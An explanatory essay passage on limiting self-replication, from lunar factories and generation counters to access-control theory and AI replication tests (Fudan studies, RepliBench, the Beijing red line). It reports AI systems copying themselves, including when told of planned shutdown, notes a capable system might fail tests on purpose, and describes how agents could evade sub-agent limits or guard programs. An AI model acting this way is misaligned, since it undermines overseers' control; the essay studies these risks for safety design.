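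Research that makes space settlement cheaper could also weaken the lunar controls, because if a lunar factory needs fewer materials from Earth, there are fewer that people on Earth can withhold. Ellery (2022), in *Lunar Demandite*, suggests that the Moon can, with certain provisos, supply all the functional materials for a spacecraft.

But substitution can be hard. Szabo argues in *Nick Szabo's Papers and Concise Tutorials* that trying to make the last 1% of a replicator's parts might leave it needing more outside supplies than before. A machine for making chips, for example, would need lenses, pure chemicals and precise motors. In the lunar plan, vacuum tubes remove the need for chips but create a need for tungsten and nickel. Withholding a part is therefore most reliable as a safeguard when making that part requires a long chain of other equipment.

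Stockpiles delay the effect of a cut-off. Suppose each lunar factory can build one copy of itself every six months, and each copy needs a fixed amount of salt from Earth. If a single delivery contains enough salt for 1,023 new factories, one factory can multiply to 1,024 in five years before the salt runs out. If people deliver enough for ten factories every six months, there can be no more than 101 after five years, and a cut-off takes effect much sooner. Small deliveries are safer, but they add to the traffic at the supply hubs and leave honest operators with little in reserve.

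Salvaging controllers from existing machines does not increase the number of controllers, so it cannot by itself produce unlimited growth, but it can raise the machines' levels. If a thousand diggers contain the same kind of controller as assemblers, then assemblers could take the diggers apart and replace them with a thousand more assemblers. Controllers supplied for level-0 machines, which cannot build, would then be running machines that can.

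Engineers often have good reasons to make salvage easy. The designers of the NASA demonstration wanted robots to take each other apart and return the pieces to the depot, so they preferred bolts to glue, welding or rivets. Ellery and Eiben point out that an evolving population would waste resources unless machines efficiently scavenged the remains of failed robots. To enforce the lower-level rule, designers would instead have to use parts that fit only one type of machine or that stop working when removed. Either choice would make ordinary repairs and recycling harder.

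## Generation counters and copying errors

A generation cap enforces the lower-level rule with a number instead of a missing part. Each machine has a counter that gives its level, and each product's counter starts one lower than its builder's. A machine at zero may not build. If the first machine starts at 13, its products start at 12 and theirs at 11, so every line ends after 13 generations of products.

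A digger on the mining site cannot build an assembler because it has no assembly tools. Under a generation cap, however, machines at different levels can be identical except for their counters. The last machine in a line has the same arms, plans and materials as the first, and ranks lower only because its counter stops it from building. If the counters failed, every machine could start an endless line.

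### How cells limit their divisions

Ellery modelled a counter for self-replicating factories on telomeres, the protective caps at the ends of chromosomes. In human cells, a telomere is the DNA sequence TTAGGG repeated many times. The machinery that copies DNA cannot copy the end of a strand, so each division shortens the telomere by 50 to 200 bases, the chemical letters of DNA. Telomeres start at 10,000 to 15,000 bases, and a cell permanently stops dividing once they shrink to between 4,000 and 6,000. This is why human cells can divide only about 50 times, which is called the Hayflick limit. In laboratory cultures, the limit ranges from 80 or 90 divisions for newborn tissue to 20 or 30 for elderly tissue.

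The cells that give rise to eggs and sperm have to escape the limit because they must keep dividing from one generation to the next. They do so with telomerase, an enzyme that uses a short built-in template to add new repeats to the ends of chromosomes. Most other adult cells do not make the enzyme, but cancer cells often start making it again. Ellery reports that telomerase is active in 85 to 90% of human tumours.

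Most of the remaining tumours lengthen their telomeres by copying DNA from one telomere to another. Tumours that depend on telomerase can also switch to this method under treatment. Other mutations disable the cell's response to short telomeres, which normally activate a protein called p53 that makes the cell stop dividing or kill itself. In about half of human cancers, the gene for p53 no longer works. Similarly, something could raise the count again in a machine's counter, or the machine could keep building after the count reaches zero because the part that should stop it is broken.

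The figures for telomerase come from tumours that doctors have found, so they cannot be used to estimate how often the limit succeeds. Rodriguez-Brenes, Wodarz and Komarova (2015), in *Quantifying replicative senescence as a tumor suppressor pathway*, modelled a growing population of abnormal cells under the Hayflick limit. Unless divisions greatly outnumbered deaths, the limit gave significant protection, stopping the growth well before doctors would diagnose a tumour. By the time a tumour is large enough to detect, its cells have probably activated telomerase, even if the original cell had not.

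The death rate matters because a population that loses many cells uses up many divisions to grow only a little. Counters would be a weaker safeguard against machines that rarely break down, since their line could grow very large before the counters ran out.

### A counter made of memory cells

Ellery would store a factory's plans in magnetic core memory, where each tiny ferrite ring holds one bit according to the direction of its magnetisation. A tail of blank memory cells, one for each permitted replication, would serve as the counter. Replication would have four stages:

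1. The parent factory removes one cell from its own tail.
2. A second counter sets the number of offspring for this generation, normally two.
3. The parent builds a blank memory for each offspring, with a tail as short as its own now is.
4. The parent copies its plans into the blank memory.

Ellery prefers physically removing a cell from the tail to changing a stored number because he considers it more robust. The parent has to shorten its own tail as well as its offspring's, because a factory still exists after copying itself and with a full tail could go on making copies forever. When a living cell divides, by contrast, the parent no longer exists and both daughters have shortened telomeres.

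A cap on generations limits the total population only if something also limits the number of offspring per machine. Ellery's tail can limit both. If a factory builds one copy for each cell it removes, a tail of 20 cells allows at most 2^20, or 1,048,576, factories, including the first.

Two offspring per generation would speed up growth, but they require the second counter, which might be a toggle switch. Ellery identifies this counter as the weak point. If the switch sticks, the parent can keep building without removing another cell from its tail. If its offspring have the same fault, they can do the same, and the population grows exponentially while every tail stays the same length. Ellery compares this to cancer and concludes that counters are vulnerable to such runaway growth. In his example of a mission to colonise the Galaxy, the first probe would build 48 offspring over 24 generations,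 so its switch would have to work correctly 24 times.

The tail is also vulnerable. A factory must make memory cells for its offspring, so it has everything it needs to make a longer tail. A construction error that added one cell would return the offspring to its parent's original level.

As a last safeguard, Ellery proposes storing a computer virus that would activate if a factory began a third offspring in one generation. The virus would disable the neural networks that control the factory by resetting each one so that it could only reproduce its own connection strengths, not do its normal work. Ellery prefers this to setting every connection strength to zero, because thin metal whiskers can grow in electronic equipment and might reconnect the circuits. The virus would need its own way of counting offspring, because a trigger that relied on the stuck switch might never activate. Like the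 lunar supply controls, the whole scheme is untested.

Freitas and Merkle describe a simpler device that counts replication cycles and cuts the machine's power line when the count reaches the limit. A machine that depends on broadcasts for power and control usually needs no counter, because people can send it a command to disable itself permanently.

Ellery and Eiben suggest protecting a counter by keeping several copies and accepting the majority value. If each of three copies has an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of being wrong, the chance that at least two are wrong is about three in a million. Voting does not help if all three copies share a design fault.

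### Tissues in which cells lose the ability to divide

The structure of living tissue is a closer model for the lower-level rule. *Optimizing homeostatic cell renewal in hierarchical tissues* explains that tissues such as skin and blood have a small number of stem cells, which can renew themselves and also produce more specialised intermediate cells. These can divide a limited number of times, and their descendants eventually become mature cells, which do the tissue's work but cannot divide. About 100,000 blood stem cells are ultimately responsible for about 100 billion mature cells a day, according to *Constrained optimization of divisional load in hierarchically organized tissues during homeostasis*. Tissues do not strictly follow the rule, because stem cells and some intermediate cells can produce others of their own type.

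In *Hierarchical tissue organization as a general mechanism*, Derényi and Szöllősi (2017) showed how this structure limits mutations. Each division can introduce new ones, so the number in a cell depends on how many divisions separate it from the original cell. Producing N cells from one requires at least log2(N) divisions along the longest line of descent, because each round of division can at most double the number of cells. They proved that a tissue needs no more than log2(N) + 2 if it has enough levels and the cells nearer the stem cells divide progressively more slowly. For a billion mature cells, that is about 32 divisions. A stem cell that produced the same billion cells directly, one at a time, would have to divide a billion times.

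Factory designers could borrow this principle by copying each new blueprint from a rarely used master, so that errors do not build up from one copy to the next.

The levels also help to remove mutations. *A deterministic model for the occurrence and dynamics of multiple mutations* explains that a mutation in a fairly specialised cell usually disappears from the tissue eventually, as new cells replace the old ones. A mutation in a stem cell can last much longer. Demeter, Derényi and Szöllősi (2022), in *Trade-off between reducing mutational accumulation and increasing commitment to differentiation*, distinguish two protections, fewer divisions and a stronger tendency for cells to specialise instead of renewing themselves, and find that a trade-off between them determines how tissues are organised. Other work by Rodriguez-Brenes and colleagues, summarised in *Minimising mutation load as a mechanism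 for low-dose hyper-radiosensitivity and induced radioresistance*, shows that abnormal cells are less likely to get past the Hayflick limit if the tissue's dividing cells have fewer divisions left on average.

Cancer statistics are consistent with these models. Humans have more than ten times as many blood cells as any other type of cell, but blood cancers are only a small share of all cancers. In data on 31 tissues that Derényi and Szöllősi discuss, a hundredfold increase in stem-cell divisions goes with only a tenfold increase in cancer. Tissues with many divisions therefore seem to have extra protection, but the data do not show how much of it comes from the levels.

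The protection fails when cells that should specialise keep renewing themselves. *Mathematical models of tissue stem and transit target cell divisions* cites strong evidence that cancer arises from a series of mutations affecting renewal and specialisation. A cell with several mutations may survive long enough to acquire more. Such failures are possible because most specialised cells still contain the genes for unlimited division. Engineers can avoid this weakness by building diggers without the tools or plans for making other machines.

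### The chance of an escape

Suppose that each act of building has a chance p of going wrong in a way that lets the product regain its builder's level. The chance that this does not happen is 1 − p. If errors are independent, the chance that it never happens in N acts is (1 − p)^N, so the chance of at least one escape is

1 − (1 − p)^N

| Chance of escape per act, p | After a million acts | After a billion acts |
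|---|---|---|
| 10^-6 | 63% | Almost certain |
| 10^-9 | 0.1% | 63% |
| 10^-12 | 0.0001% | 0.1% |

To keep the risk below 1% over a million acts of building, p has to be less than about one in a hundred million.

If a counter skips one decrease and then works normally, the line gets one extra generation, but if all the machine's descendants inherit a broken counter, the line can grow exponentially. A line that doubled every month would pass a million machines in 20 months, even if every other line ended on time.

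Differences in hardware reduce the number of acts of building that can lead to an escape. In the earlier example, with ten products per machine and six levels below the top, a million of the 1,111,110 acts of building produce bottom-level machines. If only counters stop those machines from building, an error in any of the 1,111,110 acts could lead to an escape, and with p at one in a million, the risk is 67%. If the bottom machines have no building tools, they cannot build even with a faulty counter. That leaves 111,110 acts in which an error could lead to an escape, and the risk falls to about 11%.

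Nobody has measured p for a self-replicating factory. The available figures are error rates for single units of information. The National Academies' *Build a Synthetic Self-Replicator* gives the mutation rate in bacteria as one error per billion DNA letters copied. Ellery and Eiben write that spacecraft communications typically have one wrong bit in a million, that engineers routinely achieve one in a billion, and that an error rate of one in 10^15 would be desirable for self-replicating factories.

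For a blueprint of 10 million bits, an error rate of one bit in a million would mean about ten errors in every copy. A rate of one in a billion would put an error in about 1% of copies, and one in 10^15 would put an error in about one copy in a hundred million. Most of these errors would either have no effect or break the machine, so p should be much lower than the chance of any error, by an amount that depends on the design.

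### Protecting the blueprint and the design

Engineers have proposed several measures against copying errors and other unwanted changes:

| Measure | What it prevents | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Error-correcting codes | Wrong bits in stored or copied plans | Hardware faults |
| Encrypted blueprints | Working machines built from altered plans | Faults in a counter outside the blueprint |
| Fixed neural weights | New behaviour learned after construction | Errors in the original design or its copying |
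| Non-evolvable designs | Altered machines that can still replicate | Deliberate redesign |

An error-correcting code adds extra bits to find and repair errors. The simplest method is to store every bit three times and take a vote, as with the counter. The Hamming (7,4) code needs less memory. It adds three check bits to every four data bits and can correct any single error among the seven. Reed-Solomon codes are better for damage to several neighbouring bits. They treat a group of bits as one symbol, so a burst of errors may spoil only a few symbols. One version recommended for spacecraft adds 32 check symbols to 223 data symbols and can correct up to 16 wrong symbols.

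Ellery and Eiben propose using several layers of codes and keeping perhaps five copies of the plans. They note that the overhead of error correction rises linearly as the error rate falls exponentially. But at the density Ellery gives for core memory, about a million bits per cubic metre, five copies of a 10-million-bit blueprint would fill 50 cubic metres. Ellery and Eiben also acknowledge that the codes may only slow evolution, because they leave some errors uncorrected.

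The Foresight Institute's guidelines recommend encrypting the plans of a self-replicating device so that any copying error randomises them and leaves the new machine unable to build anything. This requires a cipher in which every bit affects the whole decoded file, since in some ciphers one wrong bit spoils only one bit of the message.

A checksum, a short number calculated from the plans, can do a similar job. Freitas and Merkle suggest that a robot with the wrong checksum could stop building, mark itself for disposal or destroy itself. The counter needs separate protection because it changes with each generation and so cannot be part of a fixed blueprint.

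To guard against changes after construction, Ellery and Eiben would set the weights of each factory's neural network (the strengths of its connections) beforehand, so that the factory could not learn new behaviour. They would also block messages between factories, because communication could give the factories extra computing power. But the circuits vary slightly between factories, so the weights may need adjusting, and equipment that can adjust them might also allow learning. Ellery and Eiben consider allowing limited learning or evolution but doubt that people could fully control it. They regard partial control as more dangerous than none because it creates an illusion of control.

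A design is non-evolvable if small errors stop the machine from replicating. Von Neumann wanted his automata to evolve, so he preferred to describe a machine by the steps for building it. An error in an early step can change the whole product, which gives evolution a wider range of variations to work with. Freitas and Merkle suggest that a safe replicator should use a blueprint of its parts instead. They also argue that a replicator does not need the ability of von Neumann's automata to build anything a description can specify. Drexler, whom they quote, considers mechanical replicators brittle and thinks making one capable of evolution would be "a distinct and challenging goal".

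Ellery and Eiben point to experiments with Avida, a computer system for studying digital evolution. A self-replicating program in Avida cannot evolve if every possible mutation stops it from copying itself. Designers might be able to give factories the same property, but they would have to check the likely errors in the physical machine as well as in its program. A single surviving mutation would matter, because a line that replicates more than the others soon makes up most of the population.

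Spare copies of the plans can make a design less brittle, and Freitas and Merkle cite evidence that redundancy in a replicator's instructions helps it evolve. If one of five copies changes and the factory keeps working from the other four, the changed copy can accumulate more errors. The factory should therefore repair or erase the faulty copy as well as outvote it.

Some inherited faults never appear in the blueprint. Freitas and Merkle quote Chris Phoenix's example of a robot arm with a construction error that makes the arms it builds more likely to have the same error. They also quote the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, who compares such faults to prions, misfolded proteins that cause other proteins to misfold. Checking the plans with codes and checksums would not reveal these faults, so inspectors would have to compare new machines with a standard that the machines did not make.

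### Random errors and deliberate changes

Independent safeguards are very effective against random errors. If a machine can escape only when three safeguards fail together, and each has a one-in-a-thousand chance of failing, the chance that all three fail is one in a billion. But a person who wants the machine to replicate can disable the safeguards one at a time. Success then depends on the person's skill and access to the machine, so multiplying the failure probabilities no longer gives a useful estimate of the risk.

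A random change to the plans has about one chance in four billion of leaving a 32-bit checksum correct, but someone who changes them deliberately can calculate the new checksum and store it with the plans.

A digital signature is harder to forge, because a machine can check it with a public key but only someone with the private key can create it. People could keep the private key and sign a counter value for each new machine. Even then, someone with access to the hardware could remove the part that checks the signature.

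An intelligent machine might also remove its safeguards if it could change its own software and had a reason to make copies. It could learn from failed attempts and share a successful method with other machines of the same design, so their escapes would not be independent. Fixed weights, restricted communication and a lack of tools make such escapes less likely.

Jacobstein compares people who abuse replicators to people who write computer viruses. He suggests that, besides built-in controls, people may need active monitoring and an "immune system" to find and deactivate dangerous machines.

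## Checking what software and AI systems create

Counters and checksums work best for machines whose abilities don't change after construction. Software is harder to control because a program can make other programs without a factory, and its own level can rise long after someone checks it.

To run a copy of itself, a program needs its own files and a computer with enough memory and processing power. People have already made the computer, which is the difficult part, so the program is in much the same position as the NASA robot that only had to assemble ready-made units from a depot. The supply of computers limits how many copies can run, but programs can fill the available ones quickly. If each program took two hours to start one copy, one program could become 4,096 within a day. A lower-level rule with twenty levels below the top would have no effect on that first day, because no line of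 copies could be more than twelve generations long by then.

### Levels that rise after creation

A language model on its own only produces text. Developers add scaffolding, software that passes the model's commands to a computer and returns the results, so that the model can write files, run programs and use the internet. Further training, new data or more computing time can also make the model more capable. An AI system's level therefore depends on its model, tools, permissions and hardware, and a change to any of them can make an old assessment wrong.

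Suppose a level-3 agent creates a level-2 agent. The new agent then gains a tool that raises it to level 3, and it creates another level-2 agent, which does the same. Every act of creation obeys the rule, but the replication never ends. To prevent this, the rule has to treat upgrading an agent as building a new one. A level-4 agent could then raise another agent from level 2 to level 3, but no agent could raise itself or raise another agent to its own level.

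The moment of creation is also less clear for software. A file of instructions does nothing until a computer runs it, so one agent with permission only to write files and another with permission only to run them could together produce a new agent. A rule about software should therefore apply when a program starts running, just as a rule about robots has to cover final assembly and activation.

### Permissions and the access matrix

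Permissions are the easiest kind of level to define exactly, because a computer can store them in a table. *Protection in Operating Systems* (Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman, 1976) uses such a table, called an access matrix, to study how permissions spread. Each row belongs to a subject, such as a running program, and each column to an object, such as a file. Subjects are also objects, so programs can hold rights over one another.

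In one of their examples, a process called Sam creates two files, Code and Data. Sam then lets a process called Joe execute Code and read Data:

| | Code | Data |
|---|---|---|
| Sam | own | own |
| Joe | execute | read |

Commands change the table. Each command checks for certain rights and, if they are present, performs a fixed list of operations, which can add or delete rights and create or destroy subjects or objects. In this system, only a file's owner may give others access to it, so Joe cannot pass on the right to read Data. If the designers added a command that let any process with the right to read a file give that right to another, Joe could pass it to a third process, which could pass it to a fourth.

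Harrison and colleagues asked whether someone can always predict such leaks. They define the safety question as whether any sequence of commands can put a given right somewhere in the table where it was not before. Sharing is often the purpose of a system, so they suggest excluding trusted subjects first. For the lower-level rule, the relevant right would be the right to start new agents, and a leak would mean that a bottom-level agent could acquire it.

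Harrison and colleagues count granting a right as a leak even if the right is only temporary. In another of their examples, one process can read a file indirectly through a second process. The command adds the right to read and immediately deletes it, leaving the table unchanged, but in a real system the process could copy the file's contents in between. The same problem affects AI systems. An agent that can read its own model's files and write to another computer may be able to copy itself, even if nobody explicitly gave it the right to do so.

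### Why no general test can exist

Harrison and colleagues proved that no procedure can answer the safety question correctly for every system. They showed how an access matrix can imitate a Turing machine, a simple model of a computer that reads and writes symbols on an endless tape.

Each subject in the matrix represents one cell of the tape, and each subject owns the next, which puts the cells in order. A subject's rights over itself record the symbol in its cell and, if the machine is reading that cell, the machine's current state. Each kind of move has its own command, which deletes the old rights and adds new ones. When the machine moves past the end of the tape, a command creates a new subject for the next cell. The right that stands for the machine's final state appears in the matrix only if the machine reaches that state. A test that could always predict leaks could therefore also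 determine whether any given machine reaches its final state, and no test can do that for every machine.

This proof requires the creation of subjects, because the tape could not grow otherwise. In systems that cannot create anything, the question always has a computable answer, but finding it may take far too long. Ten processes that hold up to four kinds of right over one another have 400 possible entries, each present or absent, so there are about 10^120 possible tables. Harrison and colleagues show that the limits of real computers do not make the question easy.

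They also found that a procedure works, even with creation, for systems in which every command performs a single operation. If such a system starts with two processes, two files and four kinds of right, any possible leak can be set up in at most about 61 commands, so a checker can limit its search. But such systems are too restrictive for most purposes, because even creating a file and becoming its owner takes two operations.

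The theorem rules out a single test for all systems, but Harrison and colleagues warned against concluding that access control is hopeless. They also showed that some individual systems have no complete test of their own, though others do. O'Reilly's *Chapter 3. Foundational Results* reports that Jones, Lipton and Snyder described one in the same year that can be checked in time proportional to its size. Li and Tripunitara, in *On Safety in Discretionary Access Control*, call it a myth that the question is undecidable wherever owners control access to their own files. Their procedure for one well-known scheme of this kind takes time that grows with the cube of the input size.

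A designer who wants to enforce the lower-level rule can therefore choose a system whose leaks are predictable. Much of that predictability comes from the ordering of levels that the rule requires.

### Types that create other types

In *The Schematic Protection Model* (1988), Sandhu gives every subject a permanent type when it is created. The designer lists which types may create which others, and this list is a build graph for software.

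Sandhu proved that the safety question is decidable, and often practical to answer, if the graph has no cycles except loops from a type to itself. Where a type can create its own type, the new subject must be no more powerful than its creator. It may receive only rights that its creator also receives. The creator may gain a right over the new subject only if it also gains that right over itself, because the new subject could otherwise be easier to reach than its creator and so acquire more rights.

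These conditions remove the unlimited supply of distinguishable subjects that the Turing machine needs. Two new subjects of the same type with the same creator can do the same things, so a checker need not track every duplicate. The check covers the worst case, in which all subjects cooperate to spread rights as far as they can.

One of Sandhu's examples is a department with a head, senior members and junior members. Everyone in it can read internal documents. The head can release them to outsiders and can give senior members the power to do so, but never junior members. Sandhu then lets these users create others, giving the new users no rights beyond those of their type:

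| Creator | May create in Sandhu's example | May create under the lower-level rule |
|---|---|---|
| Head | Heads, seniors and juniors | Seniors and juniors |
| Senior | Seniors and juniors | Juniors |
| Junior | Juniors | Nobody |

In both versions, a checker can establish that no junior will ever be able to release a document to an outsider. But in Sandhu's version a junior can create another junior, which can create another, without end. The lower-level rule removes the loops, so no line of descent can contain more than three users. Sandhu's result therefore supports the rule as a way to control permissions, but controlling permissions does not by itself limit the population.

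Sandhu's conditions also allow a creation that a permission-based version of the lower-level rule would forbid. An ordinary user may create a powerful system manager to experiment with in isolation, as long as system managers cannot create ordinary users. The manager has more permissions than the user, even though it is lower in the order of creation. A designer who wants to stop agents from creating more powerful agents therefore has to compare the permissions of the creator and what it creates for every arrow in the graph, as well as check for cycles.

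Leaks can be predictable even in systems that don't meet Sandhu's conditions. UC Davis' *Foundations of Computer and Information Security* (2026) contrasts a scheme that meets the conditions, because users create only files, with the take-grant model, which doesn't, because subjects create subjects without the required restriction. Checkers can still analyse the take-grant model efficiently. A regulator should not infer from a successful safety analysis that creation will ever stop.

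In a later version of the model, several parents can create one child together, and analysis is still practical for a large class of schemes without cycles between types. This version suits AI systems in which one agent supplies a program and another starts it. But the graph has to include every parent, or the checker may miss a cycle.

The requirement that types never change is harder to apply to AI systems that gain tools or learn. *Safety Analysis of the Dynamic-Typed Access Matrix Model* (Soshi, 2000) proposes a model in which an object's type can change after it is created. A designer who permits such changes has to include them in the analysis. Revoking a permission also helps only if the agent cannot get it back. For this reason, Sandhu's worst-case analysis ignores revocation if every permission that can be revoked can also be restored. An agent's level should reflect the permissions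 it could acquire as well as those it holds.

### Sub-agents

Some AI products already limit which AI processes can start others. A main agent may start other AI processes, called sub-agents, to do parts of a task. In 2025, Anthropic's documentation for Claude Code, its programming tool, stated that sub-agents could not start other sub-agents.

This is a lower-level rule based on permission to start agents, with only one level below the top. The main agent may start sub-agents, which cannot start agents of their own. The rule keeps the chain of agents short but does not limit how many sub-agents the main agent may start, so a designer may also want to cap how many can run at once.

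A sub-agent can run on the same model as the main agent, so the restriction does not make it less capable. If it can run commands on the computer, it might start the whole product again as a new main agent, whose sub-agents could do the same. The build graph based on the documented limit would then be missing an arrow from sub-agent to main agent. A designer could close this gap by requiring every new agent, however it starts, to have a lower level than the process that started it. The limit would also have to cover agents on other computers, since an agent with the password for a rented server could start one there.

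### The Beijing red line

The best-known proposal to restrict what AI systems create would limit what they are able to do as well as what they are permitted to do. *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* (2024), the organisers' account, describes a meeting in Beijing on 10 and 11 March 2024. The Safe AI Forum, a project of the research organisation FAR.AI, held the meeting with the Beijing Academy of AI. The participants included Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Andrew Yao, who have all won the Turing Award, a leading prize in computer science.

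IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) lists red lines for AI development. One rules out AI systems that can copy or improve themselves without explicit human approval and help. It covers both exact copies and "new AI systems of similar or greater abilities".

Including similar systems closes an obvious loophole, since an AI could otherwise change a few details and claim that the result was not a copy. The lower-level rule forbids equals for the same reason. The two proposals differ on approval and on self-improvement:

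| What an AI system does | Beijing red line | Lower-level rule, ranking by ability |
|---|---|---|
| Copies itself without approval | Forbids it | Forbids it |
| Copies itself with human approval and assistance | Allows it | Forbids it |
| Improves itself without approval | Forbids it | Forbids it only if upgrades count as building |
| Creates a clearly weaker system without approval | Allows it | Allows it |

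A conditional rule lets people make exceptions when a copy would be useful, but its protection depends on how carefully they approve them. A person might examine each new system or approve ten thousand copies with a single click. The statement requires assistance as well as approval, which could keep a person involved. But people can assist without deciding whether a copy should be made, like workers who fit a fuse whenever a computer prompts them.

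An absolute rule is simpler to audit because any copy an AI system makes is a violation, so nobody has to judge whether the approval was informed. But the rule still lets people make copies, so a company could obey it by having an employee start each one, which comes close to what the Beijing statement allows.

The red line is stricter than the lower-level rule in one respect, because it covers what a system is *able* to do without approval. The organisers summarise it as a ban on developing systems with that ability. A system that could copy itself without approval but never did would obey the lower-level rule and still cross the red line.

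Later statements kept the conditional approach or focused on other dangers. The World Economic Forum (2025) gives "unauthorized self-replication" as an example of behaviour that red lines should prohibit. The IDAIS London Declaration, from the same series of scientific meetings, concentrates on cyber and biological risks and mentions loss of control over autonomous AI among the broader challenges ahead (Tsinghua University, *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration*).

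The Beijing statement puts the burden on developers to show that their systems will not cross the red lines, for instance through experiments, numerical guarantees or mathematical proofs.

### Replication tests

By early 2025, OpenAI and Google had tested some of their own models on parts of the replication task and reported that the models could complete only a few of the important parts. Pan, Dai and colleagues (2024) at Fudan University in Shanghai tested the whole task in *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line*. They gave scaffolding to two models that anyone can download, Meta's Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers a model learns in training) and Alibaba's Qwen2.5 with 72 billion.

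The researchers told each system to replicate itself and then left it alone. A trial succeeded if a separate, working copy was running at the end. The Llama system succeeded in five of ten trials and the Qwen system in nine, and neither refused in any trial. In one failed trial, a system shut down the model it was running on. The researchers also told the systems to make a copy and have the copy make another. They report that both models managed this at least once, which means the systems could produce copies that were also able to replicate.

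In March 2025 the group published a larger study, *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (Pan, Dai and colleagues, 2025). They tested 32 systems, again with ten trials each, and reported that 11 could replicate. The smallest successful models had about 14 billion parameters and could run on a personal computer. In the example they give, the success rate rose from 10% at 14 billion parameters to 70% at 123 billion. Factors other than size also matter, since the Qwen system in the earlier study had reached 90% with 72 billion.

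Ten trials give only a rough estimate of a system's success rate. Five successes in ten are compatible with a true rate from about 19% to 81%. A system with a true rate of 10% would have more than a one-in-three chance of failing all ten trials, so some of the 21 systems that did not pass may have had the ability too.

The larger objection is that the tests supplied much of what a system would have to obtain for itself outside the laboratory. In the 2024 study, the model's files were already in its working folder, suitable hardware was available, and nobody tried to stop it. This resembles the robot that replicates by pushing a fuse into a nearly finished copy. The 2025 study added harder cases, including ones where software was missing, storage was limited, or the system learned that people meant to shut it down but had no explicit instruction to copy itself. Pan and colleagues report that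 systems copied themselves in each case, which shows that such behaviour is possible but not how common it would be elsewhere.

The researchers' claim that the systems have passed the red line also needs qualification. They approved the copying by asking for it, but did not help with it. The trials are good evidence that these systems could copy themselves without human help, but much weaker evidence that they would do so without permission.

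If an AI system uses a model that runs on a company's servers, every copy of the system's scaffolding still depends on those servers, and the company can stop all the copies at once by switching the model off. The model's files act as a withheld part. This safeguard lasts only as long as the company keeps the files secret and the system cannot switch to a downloadable model.

RepliBench, a set of tests that the UK AI Security Institute published in 2025, covers more of the difficulties a system would meet outside a laboratory. It divides replication into getting resources, stealing a model's files, installing a copy on another computer, and keeping it running there. The institute tested five leading models on 86 tasks, grouped into 20 families. Given ten attempts, the best model, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in 15 of the 20 families.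 On the hardest version of each, that number fell to nine. The models had trouble with identity checks and with setting up copies that would keep running. The institute concluded that the models did not yet pose a credible threat of self-replication.

Testing tasks separately shows where a system fails, but passing each one does not prove that it can do them all in sequence. If replication had four independent stages and a system passed each 80% of the time, it would complete all four only about 41% of the time. But a system that fails a task may still replicate by finding a route that avoids it.

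All these results are now old. Every model in the Fudan studies was out by January 2025, and developers have released much more capable ones since. Success tended to rise with general ability, so the successes are still evidence of what AI systems can do, but the failures are poor evidence about newer systems.

### Ranking systems by ability

The Fudan results also show a problem with using general ability as the level. Pan and colleagues found successful replication only among models that scored above 39 on LiveBench, a public test of general ability. A system with a much higher score could create one that scored 45, and the rule would allow it because 45 is lower. Yet the new system might be just as able to replicate as its creator. If it then broke the rule, its descendants could multiply without further help from the creator. To prevent runaway replication, a rule would have to keep products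 below the threshold for replication, which depends on the tools and computers they can reach.

A single score hides differences in ability across subjects. Suppose system A is better at writing software and system B is better at biology. Which one has the lower average score depends on how much weight each subject gets, so a developer could change the weights to make a product count as lower-level than its maker without making it any less dangerous. Requiring the product to score lower in every subject avoids this, but it would forbid a weak general system from making a spelling checker that is better at spelling than it is.

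Tests can also miss abilities. Pan and colleagues quote a warning from Bengio and others that systems which lacked a capability in testing may show it in slightly different settings. Better instructions, another tool or more time may be enough to bring it out. A failure is therefore weaker evidence than a success, which shows that a system has the ability under certain conditions. A capable system might even fail on purpose. The Beijing scientists anticipated this with a separate red line against systems that consistently mislead their designers or regulators about whether they could cross the other red lines.

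Scores for individual systems, however accurate, don't measure what the systems can do as a group. If a dozen systems like the 14-billion-parameter example, each with a 10% success rate, tried independently, the chance that at least one succeeded would be 1 − 0.9^12, or about 72%. That is slightly more than the 70% chance of one attempt by the 123-billion-parameter system. Copies of the same model tend to make the same mistakes, so the real advantage may be smaller. But weaker systems can also divide a task, check one another's work and keep going for longer.

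A hundred weak agents might together create a system much stronger than any of them. This possibility undermines the looser rule for teams, which requires a product to be at a lower level than the highest-level member of its building team. Comparing the product with the highest individual score would reveal a violation only after the team had the ability to commit it, so regulators would have to test groups as well as individuals.

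### Checking programs by reading them

Since tests can miss abilities, an inspector might examine a program's code to predict what it will create. Rice's theorem, which the mathematician Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953, limits this approach. Under the theorem, no general procedure can correctly determine for every possible program whether the results it computes have a given property, unless all programs have that property or none do.

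A similar argument applies to the lower-level rule. Suppose a perfect checker could determine whether a program will ever start another program at its own level. For any program P, someone could write a new program that runs P in a sealed simulation and then starts a copy of itself if P finishes. The new program breaks the rule exactly when P finishes, so the checker could be used to determine whether any given program finishes, which Turing proved impossible.

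Despite the theorem, inspectors can still prove that particular programs are safe, and they can check features of the code itself, such as whether it contains a certain instruction. They can also use a cautious checker that approves only programs it can prove safe. It will reject some harmless programs but never approve a dangerous one, if the proofs and their assumptions are sound. Harrison and colleagues point to a similar practice with programming languages. No general test can determine whether an arbitrary grammar of a certain kind is ambiguous, but a more limited test can certify that many useful grammars are unambiguous.

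Every real computer has a finite memory, so in principle a checker could follow all its possible states. There are usually too many states for this to be practical, and the checker has to start again if the program can connect to other computers.

An inspector can read every number in an AI model and still not understand what the whole system can do. This is often a bigger obstacle than Rice's theorem, because a neural network of fixed size that produces one word at a time finishes each calculation after a known number of steps. Once scaffolding lets the model run repeatedly, write programs and use new information, its behaviour also depends on the inputs it receives along the way.

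Checking each action a program attempts is often easier than predicting whether it will ever attempt a forbidden one. A guard program can intercept each request to start a new program and block it unless the new program's level is lower than its creator's. If levels are defined by permissions, the guard can enforce the rule by giving the new program fewer permissions than its creator has.

When level means ability, the guard needs a reliable assessment of a new system before letting it run freely. The guard could start a newly trained model without tools or internet access while people test it, but the tests have the weaknesses already described. The guard must also control every way of starting a program, because an agent that can reach a computer outside the guard's control can start a system of its own level there without making a request.

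## The cost of the rule and the difficulty of getting everyone to keep it

People want self-replicating machines because a small seed can grow into a large industry. An industry that keeps the lower-level rule, whether by installing guard programs or by leaving factory plans out of its machines' memory, has to start with more top-level machines or accept slower growth.

### What a lunar industry would lose

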